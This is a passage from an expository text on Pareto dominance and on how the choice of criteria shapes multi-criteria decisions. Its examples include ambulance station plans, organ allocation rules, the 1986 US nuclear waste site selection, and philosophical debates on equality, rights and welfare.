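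This explains why no weights favour L. The mixture's weighted total is the average of J's and K's totals, so if it is lower than L's, at least one of theirs must be too. Conversely, if an option on a finite list doesn't have the best total under any positive weights, even as a tie, some mixture of the others dominates it.

Health economists call this *extended dominance* and use it to shorten a list of treatments before deciding how much a health gain is worth. They rank the treatments by effectiveness and calculate the cost per extra unit of benefit at each step. Moving from K to L costs $0.6m for two minutes, or $300,000 a minute. Moving from L to J costs $0.4m for four minutes, or $100,000 a minute. Anyone willing to pay for the first step should be even more willing to pay for the second, so it makes no sense to stop at L.

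The main objection is that the mixture may not be available. Suppose $0.5m of J's cost is rent for an extra station, which the service must pay all year. Alternating between J and K would then cost $2.75m, more than L. In medicine, a mixture can mean giving some patients the better treatment and others with the same illness the cheaper one, which a hospital may refuse to do. An average also doesn't show how bad the worst days are. If a patient in the worst district needs help within 15 minutes, L always arrives in time, but the mixture is late half the time.

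A reviewer might still drop L without using a mixture. Toffano and Wilson compare sets of options, and say that one set dominates another if, for every model of the user's preferences, its best option is at least as good as the other set's best. If the user's preferences follow a weighted sum, J and K together dominate L in this sense, because one of them has a lower total than L whatever the weights. The service therefore doesn't need L, even if it runs a single plan all year.

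But this argument depends on the weighted sum. A council that insists on a response within 15 minutes and can't spend more than $2.7m would rule out both J and K and choose L. Rejecting L therefore requires judging that a minute is always worth the same amount of money, which Pareto dominance doesn't require.

An AI system that picks the option with the best weighted total makes this judgement automatically and will never recommend L. Verel and colleagues found that when the criteria strongly agreed, nearly all non-dominated options were best under some weights, but that this share fell as the criteria came into conflict. A system that relies on weights may therefore overlook the most compromises when the criteria conflict, which is when people most want one.

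### Setting minimum standards first

A reviewer who wants to rule out plan S could require a worst-district response time of at most 20 minutes. This also rules out closing the service and leaves plans B, C and D.

Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes a rule of this kind for deciding where to use AI. Decision-makers first exclude any use that violates people's minimum rights, then compare the remaining uses on several criteria. Gains on those criteria can't make up for a rights violation. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test the rule.

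The order of dominance screening and applying a standard matters when the standard concerns something outside the listed criteria. Suppose plan B requires dangerously long crew shifts. A reviewer who screens for dominance first would drop A because B dominates it, then drop B because of the shifts, leaving only C and D. A reviewer who applies the safety standard first would drop B and keep A, since neither C nor D dominates it. If the standard only limits the listed scores, the order makes no difference, because any plan that dominates an acceptable plan also meets the standard.

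A minimum standard assumes that nothing can compensate for falling below it. That seems right for a 75-minute wait, but it is harder to defend when a plan narrowly misses the standard. If the service set the limit at 18 minutes, it would reject plan C, which takes 19, however much C improved the median. A service that sets several strict standards may also find that no plan meets them all. It then has to decide which one to relax, which means weighing the criteria against each other after all.

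### Using partial information about weights

A minimum standard does not show how to choose between B, C and D. A reviewer can narrow the choice by asking for a rough judgement about weights, such as the earlier limit of $150,000 on a minute in the worst district.

Sometimes the reviewer can rule out a plan by knowing how two criteria compare in importance, without exact weights. Suppose the service says that a minute off the worst-district time is worth at least as much as a minute off the median. Plan C is one minute faster than B on the median, but six minutes slower in the worst district and $200,000 more expensive. B must then have the better total, so the reviewer can drop C. B and D remain because either could still have the best total.

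Toffano and Wilson describe an interactive version:

1. The software finds some undominated options.
2. It shows the user a few of them and asks which one they prefer.
3. Each answer rules out some weights, and the process repeats until the user stops or the software reaches a set limit.

At each stage, the software can keep only the options that are the sole best choice under at least one remaining set of weights. Toffano and Wilson show that, if no two options are equivalent, this is the smallest list that always contains a best option, whichever of the remaining weights turn out to be right. They apply the same idea to whole branches of a decision, so if the available hotels in Paris dominate those in Lisbon as a set, a traveller can rule out Lisbon.

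The service's answer about the two kinds of minute is a value judgement. Saving a minute in the worst district helps the people who wait longest, while a faster median may help many more people. Someone who thinks helping more people matters more could reject the answer and keep C. The person who answers the questions therefore influences the result, even if they never state an exact weight.

### Choosing a shortlist

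A reviewer can also leave the final choice to someone else but reduce the number of options. Boehmer and Wittmann (2026), in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, examine how to select a fixed number of options from a frontier that is too large for anyone to compare in full. They consider three ways to judge a shortlist:

- **Uniformity** is the distance between the two most similar options on the list. A larger distance means less repetition.
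- **Coverage** is the largest distance between an option left off the list and the nearest one on it. A smaller distance means that the list represents the whole frontier better.
- **Directed coverage** is similar, but counts only the criteria on which the omitted option is better. It measures what the decision-maker loses by not seeing that option.

They measure distance by adding up the differences on each criterion. To do this for B, C, D and S, we have to put minutes and dollars on one scale, so count one minute or $100,000 as one point. The best list of two is then different for each measure:

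| Measure | Best pair | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | D and S | 68.2 |
| Coverage | B and S | 9 |
| Directed coverage | B and D | 1.7 |

Uniformity and coverage both put plan S on the list because its 75-minute wait makes it very different from the others. Directed coverage leaves it off because someone who sees B instead misses only S's 1.7-minute advantage on the median.

Boehmer and Wittmann prove that improving an option can remove it from a list chosen by uniformity or coverage, because the improvement may make it more similar to the others. This can't happen with directed coverage, but directed coverage may select two nearly identical options, which uniformity never does when enough distinct ones are available. In their experiments, the three measures gave clearly different lists, and directed coverage selected slightly better options overall.

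Choosing a measure means deciding whether variety, representation or quality matters most. Choosing the scale is a second value judgement. If a minute off the median counted as three points instead of one, the best pair for directed coverage would be B and C instead of B and D. The points work like weights, although nobody has used them to rank the plans. The person who receives the shortlist may never learn that it would have included a different plan under another scale.

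### Organ allocation

The liver study Wang describes shows how much can remain after screening. The researchers tested allocation rules from seven families on historical US records. One rule ranked every patient in the country by medical urgency, minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital.

Suppose one patient has an urgency score of 35 and is 500 miles away, while another has a score of 30 and is 50 miles away. With a penalty of 1 point per 100 miles, the first patient gets the liver, by 30 points to 29.5. With a penalty of 2 points, the second gets it, by 29 to 25. Each rule therefore already contains a tradeoff between urgency and distance that applies to every available liver.

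After removing the dominated rules, the policy community still has to choose from the frontier, and any of the methods above could narrow that choice. It could require a minimum level of access in every region, agree on the most extra deaths it would accept for a given reduction in regional differences, or ask for five rules that represent the frontier. The first two would settle part of the dispute about fairness and deaths, while the third would leave it open but determine which compromises people saw.

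People may still prefer neither of two rules. Wang describes a test for whether they consider the rules equally good. The test slightly improves the first rule, for example to one fewer death a year, and leaves everything else unchanged. If people considered the original rules equally good, they should now prefer the improved one to the second. If they still have no preference, they did not consider the original rules equally good.

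The difference affects how they should choose. Tossing a coin between equally good rules is harmless. Wang argues that when the options aren't equal and the stakes are high, picking arbitrarily often seems inappropriate, and people should deliberate until they form a preference. This is more demanding than Sen's view that Ashraf can sensibly choose either rescue.

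## How the choice of criteria decides the verdict

Plan A failed the screen because B is better on all three criteria in the ambulance table. Suppose a union representative then points out that some plans would force crew members to move house, and the service adds this as a fourth criterion.

| Plan | Median response (min) | Worst-district response (min) | Yearly cost | Crew members forced to relocate |
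|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (recommended) | 8.0 | 14 | $2.0m | 0 |
| B | 7.5 | 13 | $1.9m | 30 |
| C | 6.5 | 19 | $2.1m | 10 |
| D | 9.0 | 11 | $2.2m | 20 |

B is still faster and cheaper than A, but it does worse on relocations, so it no longer dominates A. No other option dominates A either, because A alone ranks first on the new criterion. B, C and D each still rank first on one of the old criteria. The screen now removes nothing, although no response time or cost has changed.

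### What a new criterion can change

If option x dominates option y, it still does after a new criterion is added, as long as x is at least as good as y on that criterion. If x is worse on it, x no longer dominates y.

Now suppose x dominates y on the longer list. Then x is at least as good as y on every old criterion. If x is better on any of them, it already dominated y on the shorter list. Otherwise the two tie on all the old criteria, and x is better only on the new one. A new criterion can therefore stop an option from being dominated, but it creates dominance only between options that tie on all the others. For example, a plan that matched B on speed and cost but relocated 25 people instead of 30 would tie with B on the shorter list and dominate it on the longer one.

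Exact ties are rare when scores are finely measured, so longer lists of criteria usually lead to fewer rejections. An option that is alone in first place on even one criterion can't be dominated, and someone determined to defend a plan can nearly always find such a criterion. For example, Plan A might be the only plan that keeps the Mill Road station open. Sometimes it is fair to add a criterion. A flat that counted as dominated in Lo's audit may have had more light or floor space than its neighbours, which the data didn't show.

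Shortening the list has the opposite effect. If the service dropped worst-district response time from the original table, D would be left with the slowest median and the highest cost. Every other plan would then dominate D, even though D serves the remote district best.

### An omitted criterion has a weight of zero

The US Department of Energy's *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985) writes a weighted sum as

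U = w₁U₁(x₁) + w₂U₂(x₂) + … + wₙUₙ(xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are an option's scores, U₁ to Uₙ convert each score to a common scale of value, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. If w₄ is zero, a sum over four criteria gives every option the same total as a sum over the first three. Leaving relocations out of the table is therefore the same as listing them and giving them no weight.

Let *r* be the yearly value of sparing one crew member a forced move. As before, *a* and *b* are the yearly values of a minute off the median and a minute off the worst-district time. B's advantage over A is 0.5*a* + *b* + $100,000 − 30*r*. With *a* at $100,000 and *b* at $300,000, this is $450,000 − 30*r*, so A becomes better than B once *r* exceeds $15,000.

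The short list rejects A whatever *a* and *b* are, but only because it sets *r* to zero. The long list keeps A because *r* might be enormous. Most people would probably put *r* somewhere in between, but a dominance check can't use that judgement. If B forced only one person to move, the check would still keep A, even though A would be better only if sparing that person was worth more than $450,000 a year. A minor criterion has only a minor effect in a weighted sum, but in a dominance check it can block a rejection if whoever writes the list includes it, and it has no influence if they leave it out.

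Leaving out a criterion can't change the verdict if all the options tie on it or if it ranks them exactly as a listed criterion does. When the Department of Energy (1986) compared sites for storing nuclear waste, it left out non-fatal injuries partly because it expected them to follow the number of deaths closely.

### Tests for a good list

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, two of the authors of the even swaps method, gave advice on choosing criteria in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. They ask for a list that is complete, free of redundancy and as short as possible. People should also be able to use it to tell options apart, and to judge a few criteria at a time. The French decision theorist Bernard Roy gave similar conditions for what he called a coherent family of criteria. His conditions are easy to try out on pairs of options:

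- **Completeness.** If two options tie on every criterion, nobody should have a reason to prefer one of them.
- **A clear direction.** Improving an option on one criterion, with the others held fixed, should never make it worse overall.
- **No redundancy.** Dropping any criterion should make the list fail one of the other two tests.

We can test whether the original list of ambulance criteria is complete by comparing two imaginary plans with B's response times and cost, one that relocates 30 people and one that relocates nobody. If anyone prefers the plan without relocations, the list is incomplete.

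A criterion such as "share of shifts covered by volunteers" would fail the test of direction, because some people see volunteers as a sign of community spirit and others see them as unpaid labour. If a reviewer listed the criterion twice, once in each direction, to satisfy both groups, no plan could dominate another unless the two plans tied on it.

Redundancy matters less in a dominance check than in a weighted sum. Listing cost twice doubles its weight in a sum, but an exact copy of a criterion never changes which options dominate which. A near-copy can change this. If the service listed mean response time next to the median, and a few very long waits gave B a mean of 9.5 minutes against 9.4 for A, B would no longer dominate A. The mean is redundant unless those long waits matter in a way that the worst-district time doesn't already capture.

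These tests work well for finding criteria that people overlooked, but they don't help when people disagree about what should count. If everyone agrees that forced moves are bad and nobody had thought of them, comparing the two imaginary plans quickly reveals the omission. However, a manager who believes an ambulance service exists only for its patients may see no reason to prefer either plan, while the union sees a strong one. Both have applied the completeness test correctly, and they end up with different lists of criteria. Lenders and plaintiffs who measure disparity differently are in the same position.

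Keeney and Raiffa also discuss a test of importance, which checks whether leaving out a criterion could change the best choice. For relocations, the result depends on whether *r* could exceed $15,000. A reviewer who uses this test to shorten the list of criteria has already made a judgement about weights.

### Five sites for nuclear waste

In 1986 the US government had to choose three of five shortlisted sites to study in detail as possible locations for the country's first underground store of highly radioactive waste. Each study involved digging exploratory shafts and testing the rock, and could cost as much as $1bn, according to *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites* (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987).

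The Department of Energy asked panels of specialists to score each site on 14 measures of what would happen before the store was sealed. The table gives their central estimates for 13 of them and omits non-radiation deaths among the public near the store, for which every site scored zero. A lower score is better on every measure.

| Measure | Richton Dome | Deaf Smith | Davis Canyon | Yucca Mountain | Hanford |
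|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker deaths at the store, radiation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Worker deaths at the store, other causes | 27 | 29 | 27 | 18 | 43 |
| Public deaths near the store, radiation | 0.7 | 0.5 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Worker deaths in transport, radiation | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Worker deaths in transport, other causes | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Public deaths in transport, radiation | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
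| Public deaths in transport, other causes | 5.3 | 6.7 | 8.4 | 10.2 | 11.0 |
| Harm to scenery (0–6) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Harm to historic sites (0–5) | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Harm to wildlife (0–5) | 2.67 | 2.33 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Disruption of local communities (0–4) | 2 | 1.67 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Cost of the store | $9.0bn | $9.5bn | $10.4bn | $7.5bn | $12.9bn |
| Cost of transport | $0.97bn | $1.12bn | $1.24bn | $1.40bn | $1.45bn |

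Four senior managers supplied the weights used to convert every kind of harm into an equivalent cost. Yucca Mountain had the lowest total, at $9.1bn, followed by Richton Dome ($10.2bn), Deaf Smith ($10.8bn), Davis Canyon ($11.9bn) and Hanford ($14.5bn). Hanford also ranked worst on expected leakage over the 100,000 years after the store closed, although the Department expected all five sites to stay far below the legal limits.

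Hanford ranked last overall, but no other site dominated it, because it alone ranked first on scenery and on disruption of local communities. The Department notes that no site was better than another on every objective. That rules out only strict dominance, but the table shows that no site was dominated in the ordinary Pareto sense either.

Removing criteria from the list could have made Hanford look worse or better. Without scenery, historic sites and community disruption, Yucca Mountain would have dominated it, with a better score on all ten remaining measures in the table and less expected leakage. Without the two cost measures, Hanford would have moved from last to first in the pre-closure ranking, with harms equivalent to $142m compared with $154m for Yucca Mountain. But Hanford would have cost about $5.45bn more, so it ranks above Yucca Mountain only if a dollar of public spending counts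 for less than about a fifth of a cent of harm, which is almost the same as leaving costs out.

Even Hanford's first place depended on a disputable weight. The estimates imply about 72 deaths at Hanford and 40 at Yucca Mountain, and most of the difference is among workers. The managers valued preventing a worker's death at $1m and a death among the public at $4m. If they had valued preventing a worker's death at more than about $1.4m, Yucca Mountain would have ranked above Hanford even with costs excluded.

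Other people's weights did change the ranking. Weiner and Quiggle, in *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*, repeated the analysis of the period before closure with 15 students in place of the managers, keeping the Department's assessments of the sites. Yucca Mountain fell from first place to third, behind Richton Dome and Deaf Smith, and Hanford rose from fifth to fourth. The students' results depended much less on cost. The group was too small to show much about what the public would have wanted, but its results show how far a ranking can move when the assessments of the sites stay the same.

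Davis Canyon came closer to being dominated than Hanford did. Richton Dome matches or beats Davis Canyon on every measure in the table except radiation deaths among people living near the store. If the Department had combined its measures into total worker deaths and total public deaths, Richton would have had 30.8 and 8.4, against 31.8 and 12.0 for Davis Canyon. Richton would then have dominated Davis Canyon on everything before closure. But combining the measures treats the death of someone living near the store as equivalent to a death on a distant road, so deciding how finely to divide a criterion can also be a value judgement.

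### Why diversity belongs to a set

In the Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986), the Secretary chose Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford, arguing that the cost estimates were preliminary and that the official guidelines put cost among the least important considerations. These sites are also the top three before closure when costs are left out.

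The other argument for the recommendation was that the sites should not depend too heavily on one type of rock. Richton Dome, Deaf Smith and Davis Canyon are all salt, while Yucca Mountain is tuff, a rock formed from volcanic ash, and Hanford is basalt. Two of the three sites with the best totals were in salt. If the government had chosen those three and some unforeseen problem had made salt unsuitable everywhere, it would have been left with a single candidate.

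Suppose each type of rock independently has a 20% chance of being unsuitable wherever it occurs. The chance that all three sites fail is then 4% for two salt sites and one tuff site, but 0.8% for three sites in different types of rock.

Diversity can't be another row in the table because it is a property of a set of sites. Hanford, for example, adds diversity only to a set with no other basalt site. To include diversity in a dominance check, a reviewer has to treat each set of three sites as an option. Five sites give ten such sets. Only three of these contain all three types of rock, and each of the three includes Yucca Mountain and Hanford. Anyone who insisted on three types of rock would have to choose Hanford, even if another site dominated it.

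The Department scored only individual sites. Keeney (1987), in *An Analysis of the Portfolio of Sites to Characterize*, compared sets of three and estimated that another set was better by the equivalent of $100–400m, and that studying the sites one after another, instead of all at once, would have saved about $1.7–2.0bn. Gregory and Lichtenstein (1987), in *A Review of the High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository Siting Analysis*, had some doubts about the scales and weights but considered the scoring of the five sites well done. However, they called the logic of the final recommendation "weak and unconvincing". Amendments to the law in 1987 ended the comparison, and the government studied only Yucca Mountain.

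### Equality and levelling down

Everyone involved in choosing the waste sites could agree that deaths and costs mattered. People disagree more deeply when one of them thinks a proposed criterion shouldn't count at all.

The councillor who preferred plan E to plan F was in a dispute of this kind. F is faster in the north and otherwise ties with E, so it dominates E unless the list includes the gap between the districts, which is smaller under E. The philosopher Derek Parfit set out a well-known argument against counting such gaps in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, and called it the *levelling-down objection*:

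1. If equality is good in itself, making the better-off worse off is an improvement in one respect, even if nobody gains.
2. Such a change isn't an improvement in any respect.
3. So equality isn't good in itself.

In one of Parfit's examples, some people are blind and others can see. If equality were good in itself, blinding the sighted would be better in one way, even though it would not help the blind.

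Larry Temkin, who defends equality, rejects the second premise. He agrees that blinding people would be terrible overall, but thinks it would still be better in one respect. He thinks the second premise seems obvious because people assume that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone, and he offers counterexamples. If cruel people flourish while kind people suffer, making the cruel worse off benefits nobody, but many people would call the result more just. A policy that uses up natural resources may also change who is born. If the people who live later have poor lives but would never have existed under another policy, it is hard to say that the policy was worse for them, but most people still think it was a bad policy.

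A critic can accept both counterexamples and still see nothing good in blinding people. The examples show that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone, but not that equality can make it so.

Some egalitarians reject the first premise instead. Andrew Mason has argued that equality might be valuable only when it benefits someone. On this view, the gap counts when a plan speeds up the south while slowing down the north, but not when it only slows down the north. A reviewer can't put this in an ordinary column of scores, because whether the gap counts depends on which two plans they are comparing.

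Parfit also described the *priority view*, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Someone who holds this view cares about how long the south waits, but not about the gap itself. The south waits 14 minutes under both plans, so F still dominates E.

A reviewer who agrees with Temkin has to list the gap as a criterion, and E then passes the screen. The reviewer may still believe F is clearly better overall, because the north gains three minutes and the south loses nothing. To reject E, the reviewer has to weigh the gap against those three minutes.

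### Preferences about other people's lives

When the criteria are people's preferences, a reviewer has to decide which preferences to count. Sen's 1970 article *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* shows how much depends on this choice, using the example of a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once banned as obscene. A prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let a libertine enjoy it. The libertine would like to read it, but would rather the prude had to.

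| Outcome | Prude's ranking | Libertine's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The prude reads it | 2nd | 1st |
| The libertine reads it | 3rd | 2nd |
| Nobody reads it | 1st | 3rd |

Sen asks whether society could rank these outcomes in a way that meets four conditions:

1. The method works whatever preferences people have.
2. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society does too.
3. At least two people each get to decide one private matter, such as whether to read a book.
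4. The ranking never goes round in a circle.

The prude's right over his own reading ranks "nobody" above "the prude", and the libertine's right ranks "the libertine" above "nobody". But both men prefer "the prude" to "the libertine", so the ranking is circular. No method can meet all four conditions. Unlike the two groups in Mongin's bridge example, the men agree about what will happen, so a better forecast wouldn't resolve the conflict.

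A dominance check that uses the two rankings rejects the outcome in which the libertine reads the book, because both men prefer that the prude reads it. Yet the libertine is the one who reads it if each man decides for himself. If the check keeps the same men and outcomes but its columns include only what each man wants for himself, the verdict changes. The prude wants not to read the book and the libertine wants to read it, so the outcome in which the libertine reads it gives both men what they want and dominates the other two.

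Ronald Dworkin gave a general argument for the narrower columns in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished *personal* preferences, about what someone gets, from *external* ones, about what other people get:

1. A fair count of preferences gives everyone equal weight.
2. If the count includes external preferences, how well someone does depends partly on whether other people like or approve of them.
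3. That isn't equal weight, so a fair count leaves external preferences out.

In one of Dworkin's examples, a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin argued that if their preferences count, swimmers benefit twice, once from their own wishes and once from their admirers'.

H. L. A. Hart objected in 1979 that counting an admirer's preference doesn't count anyone twice. The preference belongs to the admirer, who counts for less if it is ignored. Dworkin's rule also excludes generous preferences, such as a childless voter's wish for better schools, along with spiteful ones. Preferences about one's own life can be hard to separate from preferences about other people's lives, as Dworkin accepted. Someone who wants to live among people of the same religion has a preference about both.

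Allan Gibbard suggested another way out of Sen's puzzle, which is to let people trade their rights away. The prude could then agree to read the book in return for the libertine leaving it alone. Sen doubted that this solved the puzzle, because someone would have to check that the prude kept reading, and such monitoring would itself be illiberal. Robert Nozick argued that rights settle some matters in advance, outside the social ranking, and that the ranking applies only to what is left. In a dominance check, this means removing outcomes that violate someone's rights from the option set instead of adding a column for liberty.

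A public service could face the same choice. Suppose residents of a suburb want ambulances to reach a nearby hostel for homeless people more slowly, although this would not change their own response times. If every preference counts, a plan that delays the hostel's calls is non-dominated, because the suburb's residents like it best. If only people's preferences about their own service count, the suburb's residents are indifferent to the delay and people in the hostel are worse off, so the same plan without the delay dominates it.

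### The case for counting only welfare

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 2001, and in their book *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002), that a policy should be assessed only by its effect on how well off people are. Their proof uses the Pareto principle to rule out every other criterion.

Suppose each paramedic would be equally well off whether night shifts were assigned by lottery or by the manager's whims. An assessor who values fair procedures for their own sake ranks the lottery higher, and would give up $100 per person to have it. If the manager's system paid everyone $1 more, every paramedic would prefer it, but the assessor would still recommend the lottery, which would leave everyone worse off.

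The argument assumes that there is something, such as money, that everyone wants more of, and that a tiny amount of it never causes a sudden jump in the assessor's ranking. Under these assumptions, it works against any criterion that can distinguish two outcomes when each person is equally well off in both. It is a special case of the rule for adding criteria. On welfare alone, the manager's system with the extra dollar dominates the lottery, but if fair procedure is added as a criterion, the lottery is no longer dominated.

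An assessor can avoid the conclusion by using fairness only to break ties. The extra dollar then decides the verdict, because the options are not tied. This violates the assumption about sudden jumps, but it leaves fairness with almost no influence.

A more direct reply is that it isn't absurd for each person to give up a dollar for a fair procedure. If someone agrees with Temkin that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone, they have no reason to accept the Pareto principle in every case. Sen's puzzle gives a different reason to doubt the principle, which conflicts with even minimal personal liberty.

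Kaplow and Shavell can answer that most people dislike being treated unfairly, and that this dislike is part of their welfare. The paramedics would then not be equally well off under the two systems, and fairness would count through their feelings. But if welfare includes every feeling people have about how others are treated, it also includes the suburb's wish to delay the hostel's ambulances, and Dworkin's argument would apply to welfare as well.

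Relocations stay on the ambulance list even if only welfare counts, because being forced to move makes crew members worse off. The list could even become much longer, since a strict version would have a column for every resident and employee. Almost any change to the stations would make ambulances a little slower to reach someone, so hardly any plan would dominate another. Kaplow and Shavell would instead combine everyone's welfare into an overall judgement, which means deciding how to weigh one person's gains against another's losses.

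### Three ways to handle contested criteria

A reviewer has to check plan A before philosophers settle these disputes. One approach is to fix the list of criteria before anyone sees the options, so that nobody can add a criterion just to save A or drop one to reject it. If the service wrote down three criteria last year, A passes if crew relocations were among them and fails if they weren't.

This works only if the people who write the list don't know the options. In the nuclear waste case, the Department published its draft guidelines in February 1983, the same month it formally named nine possible sites. By the time it drew up its more formal method in 1985, it had already ranked the five shortlisted sites. The Radioactive Exchange's *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986) reported that the three sites chosen in 1986 were the same as in that earlier ranking, despite the new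 method. This doesn't show that anyone rigged the criteria, since Hanford ranked last under the new method. The Department chose Hanford only after playing down the cost measures, which shows that a fixed list offers little protection if the decision-maker can discount part of it after seeing the results.

Fixing the list in advance can cause problems even when everyone is honest. Perhaps nobody realised until plan B appeared that crews might have to move. The service could allow a late criterion if the person proposing it explains why it matters and the reviewer scores every plan on it. The reviewer should then publish the results with and without the new criterion.

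Another approach is to include every criterion that anyone seriously defends. Relocations go on the list, and A passes. Rejections under this approach are hard to dispute, because an alternative that dominates A on the full list is at least as good as A on any shorter one. Dropping a contested criterion could at worst turn the alternative's lead into a tie. But the approach is easy to exploit. A recommender can protect A by proposing keeping the Mill Road station open as a criterion, and then another if that isn't enough. Requiring someone to say who would be harmed if a criterion were ignored might prevent some of this, but a capable language model could probably produce a plausible answer for almost any criterion.

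The reviewer can also report which lists of criteria lead to which verdict. Four criteria give 15 possible lists of one or more. B dominates A on the seven lists that leave out relocations, and nothing dominates A on the eight that include them. The reviewer can summarize this as "B dominates A unless forced relocations count" and leave the service to decide whether they do.

The number of lists on each side means very little and is easy to manipulate. If a defender of A split relocations into moves within the county and moves beyond it, and every other plan involved some of each, only seven of the 31 possible lists would reject A. The share that reject A would fall from 47% to 23% without any change to the plans. A reviewer can also hide an important result in a long table of unlikely lists. It is more useful to report the smallest change that reverses the verdict, which is adding or removing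 one criterion for plan A and removing three of the Department's measures for Hanford. Even this depends on how finely the criteria are divided, so the reviewer should name the ones that matter and not just count them.

Once the service knows that only the relocation criterion keeps B from dominating A, it can look for a version of B without forced relocations. B costs $100,000 a year less than A, which is enough to offer each of the 30 crew members about $3,300 a year to move. If they all accept freely, nobody is forced to relocate. The new plan costs the same as A and is faster on both measures, so it dominates A on the full list of four criteria. The union and the manager then no longer have to agree on whether relocations belong on the list.
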